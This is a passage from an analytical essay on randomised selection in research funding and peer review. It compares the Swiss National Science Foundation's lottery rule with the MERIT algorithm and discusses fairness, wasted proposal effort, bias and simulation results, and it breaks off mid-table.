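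So the worst-case argument favours a coin toss only if the funder thinks the higher-scored proposal might have less than a 50% chance of being the better one. Ordinary noise gives no reason to think so. If the reviews are equally reliable, symmetrical errors bring that chance down towards 50% but not below it. It falls below 50% only if something pushes the scores in the wrong direction, such as reviewers marking down original ideas or unknown applicants. Goldberg and colleagues list prejudice against original ideas and junior researchers among the reasons for using intervals, so their argument is a good one for a funder that suspects bias of unknown size.

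A funder might still want the guarantee as protection against the worst case if it did little harm to average results. Goldberg and colleagues simulated review at the Swiss National Science Foundation, with 350 proposals, a third of which would be funded. On average, MERIT, the Swiss lottery and a fixed ranking based on the statistical model selected similar numbers of the truly best proposals. Ranking by raw average scores did much worse because it ignored differences in reviewers' leniency, but a fixed ranking can correct for those too. In separate worst-case tests, using intervals built from real reviews, MERIT's guaranteed share of the top candidates was up to 19 percentage points higher than the Swiss lottery's.

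These results suggest that the insurance sacrifices little expected quality, but the simulated reviewers in the main comparison were unusually reliable. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of about 0.76, compared with 0.34 at NIH. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that a funder with a trustworthy model may prefer to choose by its estimates. For a public funder that makes hundreds of awards, choosing by expected quality seems the better default, because random mistakes largely even out across that many grants. Suspected bias is again a better reason for caution than noise, because systematic mistakes don't even out.

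### How the type of lottery changes the result

Feliciani and colleagues used a computer simulation to compare ordinary peer review with the different types of lottery. Each simulated call had 100 proposals with reference evaluations between 0 and 1. Most of these evaluations were fairly high, and their standard deviation was about 0.11. The panel's random error had a standard deviation of 0.1. Leaving bias aside, the panel's verdicts therefore had a reliability of about 0.56, close to the 0.61 for three NIH reviewers, so the level of noise is realistic.

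They varied the strength of the bias, the number of reviewers, the number of available grades, the minimum grade for funding, and the share of proposals that won (25%, 50% or 75%). For each combination they generated 100 sets of proposals and ran every selection procedure 100 times on each set. They measured three things:

- Correctness is the rank correlation between the funding decisions and the reference evaluations.
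- Unbiased fairness is 1 minus the size of the correlation between the decisions and the source of bias, such as gender.
- Distributive fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, of how often each proposal won over repeated runs.

Their typical case had five reviewers, five grades, mild bias and a 50% success rate. Procedures that left more to chance were less correct but fairer in both senses. Tie-break lotteries scored about the same as ordinary peer review on correctness and unbiased fairness. This agrees with Proposition 2.1, since randomness did not improve the selection under realistic noise. The gains in fairness follow partly from the definitions, because a uniform draw ignores both gender and merit.

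The least expected result came from lotteries with a bypass, which Feliciani and colleagues tested with 10%, 50% or 90% of the grants awarded by lot. The 10% version behaved much like ordinary peer review, and the 90% version much like a draw among all fundable proposals. Several funders use this format, but the researchers found no literature that justified or even discussed the share awarded by lot. They advise funders to set it deliberately and tell applicants what it is.

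In the normal model from the table above, if the panel funds its favourites directly and draws the remaining grants from everyone else in the top 60, the winners' average quality is about 0.97 when 10% of grants are drawn by lot, 0.82 when 50% are and 0.63 when 90% are.

The width of the pool also matters. In the simulation, the pool included all remaining proposals with a sufficient grade, however far below the funding line. The narrow lottery in the table awards 20% of its grants by lot and still reaches 0.98, slightly better than the version that draws only 10% from a wide pool. A funder worried about near ties should therefore keep candidates far from the funding line out of the pool and also limit how many grants it awards by lot.

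Pool width also explains why a draw among fundable proposals did little better than a full lottery in the typical case. The minimum grade was so low that about 99 of the 100 proposals would have passed. Feliciani and colleagues also ran a more competitive case, in which a quarter of the proposals won and the minimum grade was higher. In that case, the draw among fundable proposals was clearly more correct than the full lottery, but clearly less fair on both measures. Tie-break lotteries also spread grants more evenly than a bypass lottery with 10% drawn, because many highly rated proposals tied at the funding line.

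These results concern agreement with an ideal version of the same panel, not the success of the research. They also leave out money and time, which can change the recommendation. The makers of GrantInq, a simulator that counts the hours and costs of a competition, favoured a lottery before the application stage as the most cost-effective option, according to Times Higher Education's *Research grant simulator says funding lotteries are best* (2023). Feliciani and colleagues likewise argue that if a controversial tie-break lottery performs so much like ordinary peer review, the decision to adopt it should depend on other criteria, such as cost and public acceptance.

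## What other reasons are there for drawing lots, and do they hold?

Supporters of lotteries say that, in return for any loss in expected quality, a draw brings fairness, less wasted work, less bias, bolder research, fewer people rejected everywhere, or better evidence about what grants do. The size of these benefits often depends on how wide the pool is.

### Fairness between near-equal applicants

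The philosopher John Broome argues in *Selecting people randomly* (1984) that a utilitarian approach cannot explain when fairness requires random selection. His influential account of why a lottery can be fair starts from claims. A claim is a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to that person, rather than because the world would be better for it.

Piller stresses in *Treating Broome Fairly* that fairness, for Broome, concerns only how people with claims fare relative to one another. A hospital with one kidney and two equally entitled patients would be perfectly fair if it gave the kidney to neither, though that would obviously be wrong. Giving it to one patient outright would be unfair to the other. Tossing a coin would be fairer than that but not perfectly fair, because the procedure treats both patients alike but the outcome is unequal. The hospital should toss the coin if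 the good of using the kidney outweighs the unfairness that remains.

Unlike expected quality, this gives a funder a reason to draw lots instead of funding whichever proposal arrived first. But it assumes that applicants have claims. Funders mostly support research for what it produces, and a researcher is not owed a grant the way a patient may be owed treatment. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) counts merit as a possible ground for a claim. It holds that the best candidate for a job has no claim on a company that isn't hiring, but may acquire one when it starts. A call for proposals looks similar, since the funder has invited people to compete on stated criteria. So applicants probably have claims, but weaker ones than the patients have.

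A more common objection is that claims are almost never exactly equal. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, lists George Sher, David Wasserman and Peter Stone among the philosophers who accept a lottery only when claims are exactly equal. On that view, a panel with proposals scored 4.28 and 4.26 has no tie to break. Broome thinks it implausible that someone who deserves a 50% chance when claims are equal should have no chance when their claim is slightly weaker. He proposes a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is roughly proportional to the strength of their claim.

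In Brad Hooker's counterexample, one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. Even a lottery weighted 999 to 1 might give it to the wrong person. Piller replies that Broome's theory does not recommend a lottery here, because fairness depends on the outcome as well as the procedure, and neglecting a much stronger claim is so unfair that the person who has it should get the medicine without a draw. Jain and colleagues respond to Hooker with what is in effect a lottery with a bypass, giving some of the places to the strongest candidates and holding a weighted lottery for the rest.

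Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that the weights a fair lottery requires are almost impossible to calculate. That matters less in a near tie, where equal chances are a reasonable approximation. Lazenby (2014) argues that any difference in the fairness of the outcome, however small, takes priority over whatever fairness a lottery adds. If he is right, a funder that thinks the higher-scored proposal has a 58% chance of being better should fund it rather than draw lots. The fairness argument for drawing lots in near ties therefore depends on Broome being right that a small difference in claims shouldn't by itself decide who wins.

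The fairness argument is strongest where reviewers are biased as well as noisy. If only random error decides who comes 30th and who comes 31st, near-equal applicants already have near-equal chances, and there is less reason to add a draw. But Jain and colleagues argue that human inconsistency is a poor substitute for a lottery, because social biases concentrate the bad outcomes on the same groups.

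### Keeping bad reasons out

Peter Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw* defends lotteries for their "sanitizing" effect, which is that they keep bad reasons out of a decision. They also keep out good reasons, so Stone recommends a lottery only when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good. His paper *Three Arguments for Lotteries* contends that the usual arguments from indeterminacy, fairness and incentives all reduce to this effect.

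Stone's test gives good support for drawing lots among near-tied proposals. The good reason that a draw ignores is a small difference in score, which is weak evidence of which proposal is better. If a panel instead reopens the discussion, it has little evidence of merit to go on, and a famous name or a persuasive panel member can easily decide the matter. The case for a draw is weaker in a wide pool, where it also ignores large differences in score.

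A review of Stone's book objects that he conflates preventing partiality with giving people equal chances. A panel that settled ties by time of submission, without knowing the times in advance, would be impartial, but applicants with a large grants office might submit earlier and win more often. Stone's argument supports any rule that reviewers can't influence, so justifying equal chances also requires something like Broome's argument.

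Instead of drawing lots, the panel could simply take one of the proposals. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing, which is based on a preference, from picking, which happens when one is indifferent. Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, uses grocery shopping as an everyday example. A shopper facing identical tins needs no reason to take the left one. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, separates picking from a formal lottery and holds that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification.

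Picking among applicants differs from a shopper picking among tins because applicants care who is picked. They also cannot check whether a panel that says it picked arbitrarily was really indifferent. A public draw lets them see that the draw alone decided between them.

Losing applicants may still feel that they are owed a reason about their proposal, and "you lost the draw" is not one. Spiekermann argues that losing a draw can still be a good reason if the funder can truthfully add that the applicant could easily have won. A coin toss passes this test, since the slightest disturbance would have changed the result. A lottery number that a university assigned to the applicant 25 years ago fails it, even if the number was random, because with a different number the applicant might have studied elsewhere and become quite a different person. A funder should therefore hold a fresh draw after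 the review rather than reuse an old number or the applicant's date of birth.

Even without a lottery, funders could often tell applicants rejected near the funding line that another set of reviewers might have funded their proposal, but they rarely do. With a partial lottery, funders have to tell applicants which part of the decision was judgement and which was luck, and they can still send everyone the reviewers' comments. This answers the demand for reasons fairly well, though it will not satisfy applicants who want merit to decide everything.

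### Less work on proposals

*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports from several surveys that writing one proposal takes about 25 to 50 days. At success rates of 10 to 25%, applicants together spend 100 to 500 working days for each grant awarded. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) uses the economic theory of contests to explain why competition produces so much work and how a lottery could reduce it.

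In their model, each researcher has an idea of scientific value v and decides how strong a proposal to write. Stronger proposals take more time, but a good idea makes a strong proposal easier to write, which is why proposals help funders find good ideas. Each researcher picks the strength that maximises

(v₀ + v) × chance of funding − (1 − k) × cost of writing

Here v₀ is a private reward for winning, such as promotion, and k is the share of the writing cost that the researcher gets back through clearer thinking. Costs are measured in lost research.

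The mechanism is easiest to follow if reviewers make no mistakes:

1. Researchers with ideas below the funding line expect to lose and don't apply.
2. Those above it must write proposals so strong that the researcher just below the line would gain nothing by matching them.
3. For the researcher at the line, the unrecovered cost of writing therefore equals the full reward for winning.
4. When the funder awards fewer grants, the line moves up to a better idea, whose owner would be willing to work harder. Everyone who still applies has to work harder too.

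Now suppose that the funder has 15 grants for 100 researchers, lets the best 45 proposals qualify, and draws the winners from those. Qualifying is worth only a third of a grant, so researchers put in a third of the work that they would if all 45 were funded. The funder also awards a third as many grants, so the work per grant is the same as in a competition with 45 grants. Gross and Bergstrom's main result is that the efficiency of a lottery depends on the share of proposals that qualify, not on the share that the funder can fund.

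Their illustrative settings give the following totals with error-free reviewers, in units where the best possible project is worth 1.

| 100 researchers, 15 grants | Competition | Draw among the best 45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers who apply | 15 | 45 |
| Value of the funded research | 12.1 | 10.0 |
| Research lost to writing | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| Net value | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Net value if winning also brings a private reward of 0.25 | −0.7 | 1.3 |

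The draw funds weaker projects on average, but its savings outweigh that loss. When researchers also want grants to advance their careers, the competition displaces more research than it supports.

Gross and Bergstrom did not fit these settings to data, so the sizes mean little. The competition in the table also assumes error-free review. If reviewers struggle to tell strong proposals apart, researchers gain less from polishing a proposal further and stop sooner. Noisy competitions therefore waste less effort, and a lottery would save less.

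When Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its applications in 2014, researchers spent more time on their proposals. This is one observation that supports the mechanism, since it is what one would expect if effort depends on the prize and the number of competitors rather than on the length of the application.

### Does the effort do any good, and who applies?

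Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, cite Kyle Myers's objection that a lottery may fail to improve welfare if work on proposals has wider benefits, such as producing valuable ideas. They also describe a model in which applicants can invest in the real merit of their projects. If the funder wants to support only exceptional projects, its best rule in that model is a strict threshold without randomness, because a lottery would weaken the incentive to invest. In another model, effort only makes a project look better than it is, and a lottery can be optimal because it makes exaggeration less rewarding. The case for saving effort therefore depends on what share of the effort improves the research rather than only the proposal. Gross and Bergstrom assume one third in their main example, but nobody seems to have a good estimate.

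Another objection is that a lottery can encourage more researchers of low merit to apply. In a model by Jérôme Adda and Marco Ottaviani, which Carnehl and colleagues summarise, researchers know their own merit, and applying takes effort. The funder sees only a noisy signal of merit and funds everyone above a cutoff. Researchers who expect to fail don't apply, so the effort required screens out some of those with low merit before the funder evaluates anyone. Noisier evaluation, or a lottery for cases near the cutoff, makes success depend less on merit, so more of them apply.

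Gross and Bergstrom's model also predicts more applicants under a lottery, 45 instead of 15 in the example, but less total work because each writes a less elaborate proposal. If most of the work of applying is fixed, such as forms, budgets and approvals, applicants cannot save much on each proposal, and a lottery could increase the total. It would also give reviewers more to read, which Gross and Bergstrom leave out.

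How strongly a lottery attracts weak applicants depends on the pool. In the earlier example of a panel with 100 proposals and 30 grants, under the same assumptions, the narrow lottery draws six winners from the proposals ranked 25 to 40.

| Applicant's true quality | Ordinary ranking | Narrow lottery | Draw among the top 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better than 90% of applicants | 88% | 85% | 50% |
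| Average | 15% | 16% | 35% |
| Better than 20% of applicants | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The narrow lottery barely changes anyone's incentive to apply. The wide lottery more than doubles an average applicant's chance of a grant. It might also discourage some of the best applicants, whose chance falls by nearly 40 percentage points.

Adda and Ottaviani tested their theory on a change in how the European Research Council divided its budget between fields. They found support for their prediction that less noise in a field reduces applications there and increases them in other fields. The study concerns noise rather than deliberate lotteries, but applicants have little reason to treat the two differently. So where a funder divides its budget in proportion to demand, a panel that introduced a wide lottery would attract more applications and take money from the other panels.

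The narrow lottery avoids this problem but saves little effort. It still awards 24 of the 30 grants by ranking, and researchers near the line have a reason to work harder to avoid the draw. Gross and Bergstrom found that in an intermediate design, where proposals in higher tiers have better chances, wasted effort and the value of the funded projects were both between those of a competition and a simple lottery. A funder that wants to cut work on proposals substantially therefore has to accept lower-quality winners. A smaller penalty for losing, or a rule against reapplying too soon, might reduce that work with less loss of quality.

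Lotteries might also save reviewers' time. Carnehl and colleagues consider a funder with one grant, using an abstract model in which checking takes effort. The funder asks applicants to rate their own merit, checks the highest rating in depth if it exceeds a threshold, and draws lots if none does. Checks that take more effort justify a higher threshold and more frequent draws. But the draw is optimal only if the applicants looked alike from the start. If the funder expected more from one of them, an optimal rule would give that applicant the grant whenever nobody passed the threshold.

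### Bias and original ideas

Valdivia, in *A Lottery for the Republic of Science*, argues that drawing winners from a pool of meritorious proposals may reduce the influence of prestige, personal favour and unconscious bias. It does so within the pool, where winners are chosen at random. But all three can still influence reviewers when they decide who enters the pool and, in a lottery with a bypass, who skips the draw.

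Suppose two applicants are equally good and an unbiased score would put both at the funding line, but reviewers mark one down by 0.3 standard deviations for working at an unknown university. In the model used for the last table, if few applicants suffer this penalty, an ordinary ranking gives the unpenalised applicant a 50% chance of funding and the penalised applicant a 30% chance. The narrow lottery changes these chances only to 49% and 31%, because the penalised applicant is still much less likely to be funded directly and more likely to fall below the pool. A draw among the top 60 gives them 47% and 42%.

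So the narrow lottery removes only about a tenth of the disadvantage, and the wide one removes about three-quarters. The wide lottery does less for applicants near its threshold, because a lower score can keep them out of the draw. A draw before any review, like the one Luebber and colleagues studied in Germany, has no such threshold, but reviewers can still be biased when they judge the full proposals.

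The amount of bias that a draw could remove also varies. Schweiger and colleagues conclude that gender bias in review scores and grant decisions has declined considerably over recent decades. Recent reviews found no significant difference in success between men and women after controlling for performance and other factors, although women received smaller awards and won fewer when they reapplied. A draw would not correct the difference in award size. Schweiger and colleagues also cite studies in which reviewers favoured applicants from their own field, a bias that a draw inside the pool could reduce.

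Supporters of lotteries often add that a draw would fund bolder research. The modelling paper *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* says that lotteries would "likely" fund more innovative, high-risk work, but it cites earlier supporters for this and does not test it. The idea combines two claims, that reviewers undervalue risky proposals and that a lottery would correct for this.

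Some evidence supports the claim about reviewers. Schweiger and colleagues describe a study of the European Research Council that found a bias against applicants with a record of high-risk research. They mention other studies with similar conclusions but call for more evidence. Results from Japan are mixed. Compared with block funding, competitive grants there were associated with more novel papers among senior, high-status and male researchers, but with less novel papers among junior, lower-status and female researchers. The Japanese study could not establish whether the type of funding caused these differences.

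Even if reviewers do undervalue risky work, a lottery helps only the risky proposals that they let into the pool. At the European Research Council, the bias was strongest in the first stage, when panel members read a short description and a CV. If a funder used that stage to select the pool, many risky proposals would be rejected before the draw. A low threshold for entry would let more of them in. Researchers might also propose bolder projects if they expected reviewers' tastes to matter less, but this is speculative. Funders can encourage risk in other ways, such as by offering longer grants. Schweiger and colleagues cite a life-sciences study in which programmes that rewarded long-term success produced more breakthroughs than short grants with fixed deliverables.

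### When everyone uses the same score

Jain, Creel and Wilson consider what happens to one person across many selections. According to figures they cite, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, buy automated hiring tools from the same vendor. If employers rank applicants with the same model, its mistakes fall on the same people everywhere.

Suppose four employers each interview 25 of the same 100 applicants. If they all give each applicant the same score, they interview the same 25 people and the other 75 get no interview. Now suppose each employer invites the top 12 directly and draws its other 13 by lot from the next 26. Each of those 26 has a 50% chance of being drawn by any one employer and, because the four draws are independent, about a 6% chance of losing all of them. The employers still hold 100 interviews in total, but on average these go to about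 36 people instead of 25, and about 64 get none.

Jain and colleagues measure the systemic exclusion rate, which is the share of people whom every selector rejects. In their simulations, each selector chose a quarter of the candidates and saw a slightly different, noisy estimate of their claims. With more than two selectors, a partial lottery that gave up about 2% of expected utility cut systemic exclusion by over 20%. In an experiment on Swiss unemployment records, they gave half the places to the people with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment and drew lots for the other half among those near the cutoff. The share of places that went to people who stayed unemployed long-term fell by only 0.8%.

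The 62 lowest-ranked people in the four-employer example still get nothing. If the shared model scores someone far too low, a draw near the cutoff doesn't help them. Employers could break the pattern without a lottery by using different models with different errors. This might help such people more, though independently built models can still share biases from their data.

The argument does not depend on reviewers being unable to tell candidates apart. It is more persuasive for hiring than for research grants as funders now award them, because human panels at different funders already disagree a good deal and a rejected proposal can succeed elsewhere. But a similar pattern can develop over time. Jain and colleagues point out that one success often strengthens a person's case for the next, so an early mistake by evaluators can affect a whole career. A draw among near-equal applicants makes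 early success depend less on a shared or repeated bias, although the effects of luck in the draw can build up in the same way.

### Learning what a grant does

Jain and colleagues also note that selectors observe outcomes only for the people they select. A funder that always follows its ranking never finds out what the proposals it rejected would have achieved. Comparing winners with losers afterwards does not show what the grants did either, because the winners were, at least in the reviewers' judgment, better to begin with.

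A draw solves this problem inside the pool. Only chance separates the winners from the losers there, so if the winners later publish more, the grant is the likely reason. In the narrow lottery, about four of the six drawn grants go to proposals ranked below 30th place, which the ordinary ranking would have rejected, so the funder can see how they turn out. The proof against lotteries does not rule out this benefit, because it concerns the quality of one set of winners and not what the funder learns for later rounds.

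But a narrow lottery provides little evidence per call about what funding achieves. With six winners and ten losers per call, a funder would need to combine about 50 calls to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and eight or nine calls for an effect of 0.5. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) describes a trial at the University of Leeds that drew one winner from six applications, far too few to measure what the money achieved.

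Funders can learn something about a grant's effect without a lottery by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line, because noise has sorted them almost at random. A draw makes the comparison more reliable because the funder knows each applicant's exact chance of winning and no panel member can tip the result towards a favourite. With either method, the estimate applies only to candidates of roughly that standard. It also compares winning the grant with whatever the losers did instead, and some of them will have found money elsewhere.

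## How should selection probabilities be set?

A funder that draws lots has to decide who enters the draw and with what chance. Each of the four rules below uses the reviews of n candidates for k places to assign each candidate a selection probability. The probabilities add up to k, so raising one candidate's chance means lowering someone else's.

### A uniform draw above a threshold

The simplest rule needs one score per candidate and a threshold.

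1. Reject every candidate who scores below the threshold.
2. Count the candidates who remain, and call that number m.
3. Draw k of them at random, which gives each a chance of k/m.

Giving every proposal that passes a threshold the same chance is easy to explain and to check. But suppose 60 proposals pass a threshold of 4 and the funder has 30 grants. Three reviewers gave one proposal scores of 5, 6 and 6, and three others gave another 4, 4 and 4. In about a quarter of draws, the second proposal gets a grant and the first does not. Goldberg and colleagues consider this unacceptable. They say that one proposal dominates another if its whole quality interval lies above the other's, and that a funder should never select the dominated proposal and reject the one that dominates it.

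The rule also moves the arbitrary cutoff without removing it, since a proposal just above the threshold has a 50% chance of a grant and one just below has none.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) compared ways of choosing a few more papers to accept from 10,625 that ICLR, the machine learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. At all four budgets tested, the papers with the highest average scores later collected more citations than a random draw would have. This suggests that a wide uniform draw gives up some quality. However, the draw had no quality threshold and citations are a rough measure of quality, so the result can't be used to estimate how much a funder would lose.

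A uniform draw makes more sense where the evaluators' judgments carry almost no information about which candidates are better. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 hardly agreed at all on which papers deserved talks. If committees at other conferences agree as little, choosing talks by a draw among accepted papers loses very little information. The USENIX Security conference planned to allocate its long talks this way in 2025, and the database conference SIGMOD also used randomness to choose talks that year.

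### The Swiss rule

*Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes the statistical model the foundation uses to decide which proposals are too close to call. Like the simple model used so far, it splits each score into quality, leniency and error. It is Bayesian, so it starts with broad assumptions about how much quality and leniency vary, then uses the scores to calculate a probability distribution for each proposal's true quality. The decision rule then has five steps.

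1. For every pair of proposals, calculate the probability that each is the better one.
2. Calculate each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival is better.
3. Sort the proposals by expected rank and put a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the k-th.
4. Give each proposal a quality interval, in this case a range that contains its true rank with a probability of 50%.
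5. Fund the proposals whose intervals lie entirely above the line and reject those entirely below it. Draw lots for the remaining grants among proposals whose intervals contain the line.

Suppose A has an 80% chance of being better than B and a 95% chance of being better than C, and B has a 70% chance of being better than C. A's expected rank is 1 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 1.25. B's is 1 + 0.80 + 0.30 = 2.10, and C's is 2.65. The gaps between these expected ranks reflect how probable the order is under the model, which a plain ranking of 1, 2, 3 would not show.

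A funder could benefit from the Bayesian ranking even without a lottery, by simply funding the top k proposals. Heyard and colleagues simulated panels of 10 members scoring 50 proposals whose true order was known. The mean squared error of the ranks was 4.31 when they ranked by average score and 3.72 with the Bayesian method.

The 50% figure in step 4 determines how much the rule leaves to chance. Heyard and colleagues call it a political choice, because lotteries are controversial and narrow intervals keep the draws small. But it is a weak standard of proof, because a 50% interval normally leaves a 25% probability on either side. A proposal funded without a draw may therefore have almost a one-in-four chance of belonging below the line. With 95% intervals, that chance would be at most 2.5%, but many more proposals would enter the draw.

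Heyard and colleagues applied the rule to scores from the foundation's February 2020 fellowship call. Three of the five panels would have needed no draw. In medicine, the rule would have funded five applications outright and rejected five, leaving four in a draw for two fellowships. In science and engineering, it would have funded four and rejected ten, also leaving four in a draw for two fellowships. Across all five panels, only 8 of the 79 applications under discussion would have entered a draw.

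They also applied it to 353 research proposals competing for 106 grants. When Goldberg and colleagues reproduced that case, about 99 proposals were funded outright and 13 (3.7% of the total) entered a draw for the other seven grants.

The draw was so small partly because the panel members agreed closely. Their scores for the research proposals had a reliability of 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for the fellowships, where the data covered only the middle group of applications. But agreement within a panel can be misleading, as it was in the NIH study that Carnes and Pier described. The Swiss model can correct for differences in strictness between panels, but it cannot detect from one panel's scores that another would have favoured different proposals. If Swiss panels differ in that way, the intervals are too narrow and the draw should include more applicants.

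### Other ways to build quality intervals

A funder that doesn't trust such a model can build intervals in other ways. Goldberg and colleagues suggest several.

- The interval can run from the lowest score to the highest. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 give an interval from 3 to 5.
- The funder can leave out one reviewer at a time and recalculate the average. The same three scores then give an interval from 3.5 to 4.5.
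- If some panel members did not score a proposal, the funder can fill the gaps with the worst and then the best possible score. Suppose eight members give an average of 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 6 and a ninth is absent. The average of all nine could be anything from 4.1 to 4.7.
- If several statistical models of the reviewers are plausible, the interval can cover most of their estimates.
- If reviewers score several criteria separately, the interval can cover the totals that result from different reasonable weightings.
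- If experiments have shown roughly how much reviewers mark down, say, junior applicants, the funder can widen those applicants' intervals accordingly.

These intervals measure different things. The range from lowest to highest score tends to widen as more reviewers read a proposal, even though more reviews ought to make the funder surer of its quality. Intervals built by filling in missing scores shrink to single points when every member scores every proposal, however noisy the scores are. A funder therefore has to decide which kind of uncertainty it is worried about before choosing a method.

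### MERIT

MERIT, the algorithm that Goldberg and colleagues propose, needs only the quality intervals and the number of places.

1. Select every candidate whose interval lies above at least n − k others, because that candidate must be among the true top k. Reject every candidate who has at least k intervals above their own.
2. For the other candidates, find the probabilities that maximise the expected number of true top-k candidates selected, assuming the least favourable ranking that the intervals allow.
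3. Wherever one candidate dominates another, move probability from the dominated candidate to the dominating one until the first has no chance or the second is certain of a place.
4. Draw k candidates with the resulting probabilities.

Step 2 follows the earlier worst-case argument. The number of possible top-k groups can be extremely large, so MERIT starts with only a few constraints. It finds the best probabilities under those constraints, looks for the ranking under which these probabilities do worst, adds that ranking as a new constraint, and repeats until no ranking gives a result worse than the guarantee. In tests with up to 11,520 candidates, this took fewer than 30 rounds and less than five minutes on a laptop.

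Step 3 cannot weaken the guarantee. Whenever the dominated candidate is truly in the top k, the candidate who dominates them is too.

Here are four proposals with invented intervals that overlap as they do in one of Goldberg and colleagues' examples. When the Swiss rule uses the midpoints as its estimates, it gives the same probabilities as MERIT.

| Proposal | Quality interval | Midpoint | Chance with one grant | Chance with two grants |
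| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.5 to 8 | 6.75 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 to 7 | 4.5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 0 | 1/3 |

With one grant, proposals 1 and 2 each get a one-half chance, because only they could be the best. With two grants, proposal 1 is certain to be in the top two, because only proposal 2 could beat it. The other proposal in the top two could be any of the remaining three. If the funder gave one of those three less than a one-third chance, that one might turn out to be the right choice, so it is safest to give each a one-third chance.

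MERIT considers only whether the intervals overlap. Proposal 2 has a higher midpoint than proposals 3 and 4 and could be much better than either, but it gets the same chance of selection. Equal chances are reasonable if the funder distrusts the numbers but wasteful otherwise. MERIT also assumes that all grants cost the same, and it is harder to explain to applicants than a rule with a single cutoff.

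### How many candidates enter the draw?

Goldberg and colleagues ran MERIT and the Swiss rule on real reviews of the 353 Swiss proposals, 4,035 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2024, and 11,520 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. They imagined using the rules to allocate prominent talks at NeurIPS and to decide which papers to accept at ICLR. In the table, "sure" is the share of all candidates selected without a draw.

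| Reviews and type of interval | Swiss rule: sure | Swiss rule: in the draw | MERIT: sure | MERIT: in the draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swiss grants, from the Swiss model | 28.0% | 3.7%, each with a 54% chance | 28.3% | 3.4%, each with a 50% chance |
| Swiss grants, filling in missing scores | 5.4% | 26.9%, each with a 92% chance | 5.4% | 26.9%, with chances of 75 to 94% |
| NeurIPS talks, leaving out one reviewer | 3.4% | 17.9%, each with a 34% chance | 3.4% | 16.5%, with chances of 36 to 94% |
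| NeurIPS talks, from a statistical model | 4.0% | 27.5%, each with a 20% chance | 2.2% | 25.7%, with chances of 16 to 83% |
| ICLR papers, leaving out one reviewer | 22.0% | 22.8%, each with a 44% chance | 11.1% | 32.4%, with chances of 51 to 88% |

For the Swiss grants, the choice of interval matters far more than the choice of algorithm. Whichever algorithm the funder uses, filling in missing scores increases the number of proposals in the draw from 12 or 13 to about 95, and leaves only about 19 of the 106 grants certain. Announcing a draw "among proposals of similar quality" is therefore uninformative unless the funder also explains how it measures similarity.

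The conference results differ more, because the Swiss rule gives everyone in the draw the same chance, while MERIT can give an 83% chance to a candidate who is probably safe and a 16% chance to one who probably isn't. Still, when Goldberg and colleagues simulated a conference with 1,000 papers and 1,000 reviewers, the two rules picked similar numbers of the truly best papers on average. All the methods did much worse when reviewers differed in how widely they spread their scores as well as in leniency. The Swiss model doesn't account for differences in spread.

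### When a larger budget lowers a candidate's chance

In the four-proposal example, proposal 2's chance of being funded oddly falls from a half to a third when the funder finds money for a second grant, so its applicant would do better if the funder had less to give away.

This happens because the funding line moves down as the budget grows. It can then cross a cluster of intervals that it missed before, so the number of candidates in the draw rises faster than the number of places. In the real Swiss data, raising the budget from 89 to 90 grants cut some proposals' chances from 0.75 to 0.524 under the Swiss rule. The second figure is 11/21, which suggests that 21 proposals were then competing for 11 grants.

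A uniform draw has the same fault if the threshold depends on the budget, but not if the funder fixes the threshold in advance, because a larger budget then means more grants for the same candidates.

Goldberg and colleagues prove that no rule can always give MERIT's guarantee and also ensure that a larger budget never lowers any candidate's chance. They modify MERIT by calculating the probabilities for one grant, then two, and so on, without letting any candidate's chance fall as grants are added. In the example, proposal 2 would keep its one-half chance, and proposals 3 and 4 would each get a one-quarter chance. The guaranteed number of top-two proposals then falls from 1.33 to 1.25. That loss seems small enough to accept, because a funder would struggle to defend in public a lower chance caused by a larger budget, particularly if the extra money arrives after it has told applicants their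 chances.

### When one review changes everything

Near the edge of a lottery pool, a small difference in score can greatly change a proposal's chance of funding. Suppose a funder has two grants, gives one to the strongest proposal, and tosses a coin between the next two. One reviewer then raises a fourth proposal's score by a point, enough to bring it into the pool. Its chance rises from 0 to a third, and the chances of the other two in the pool fall from a half to a third.

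The Swiss rule can react even more strongly to a small change in an estimate. Suppose ten proposals compete for three grants. Three proposals have an estimate of 1 and an interval from 0 to 2, and the other seven have intervals from 0 to 0.99. The line is at 1, so the rule funds the first three and rejects the rest. If the third proposal's estimate falls to 0.99, with an interval from 0 to 1.98, the line also falls to 0.99. All ten intervals now contain the line, so every proposal has a 30% chance of funding.

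In both cases all the intervals overlap, so MERIT gives each of the ten proposals a 30% chance. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a slight change in one interval can never make MERIT swing between these two extremes, as long as at least two candidates win and at least two lose.

Selection probabilities can still change a lot when one score changes by one point. Goldberg and colleagues (2026) searched real reviews for the one-point change to a single score that shifted selection probabilities the most in total. They built the intervals by leaving out one reviewer at a time, so the results for Swiss grants do not describe the foundation's actual intervals. With places for 10% of candidates, the largest shift in any one candidate's chance was as follows.

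| Reviews | MERIT | Swiss rule |
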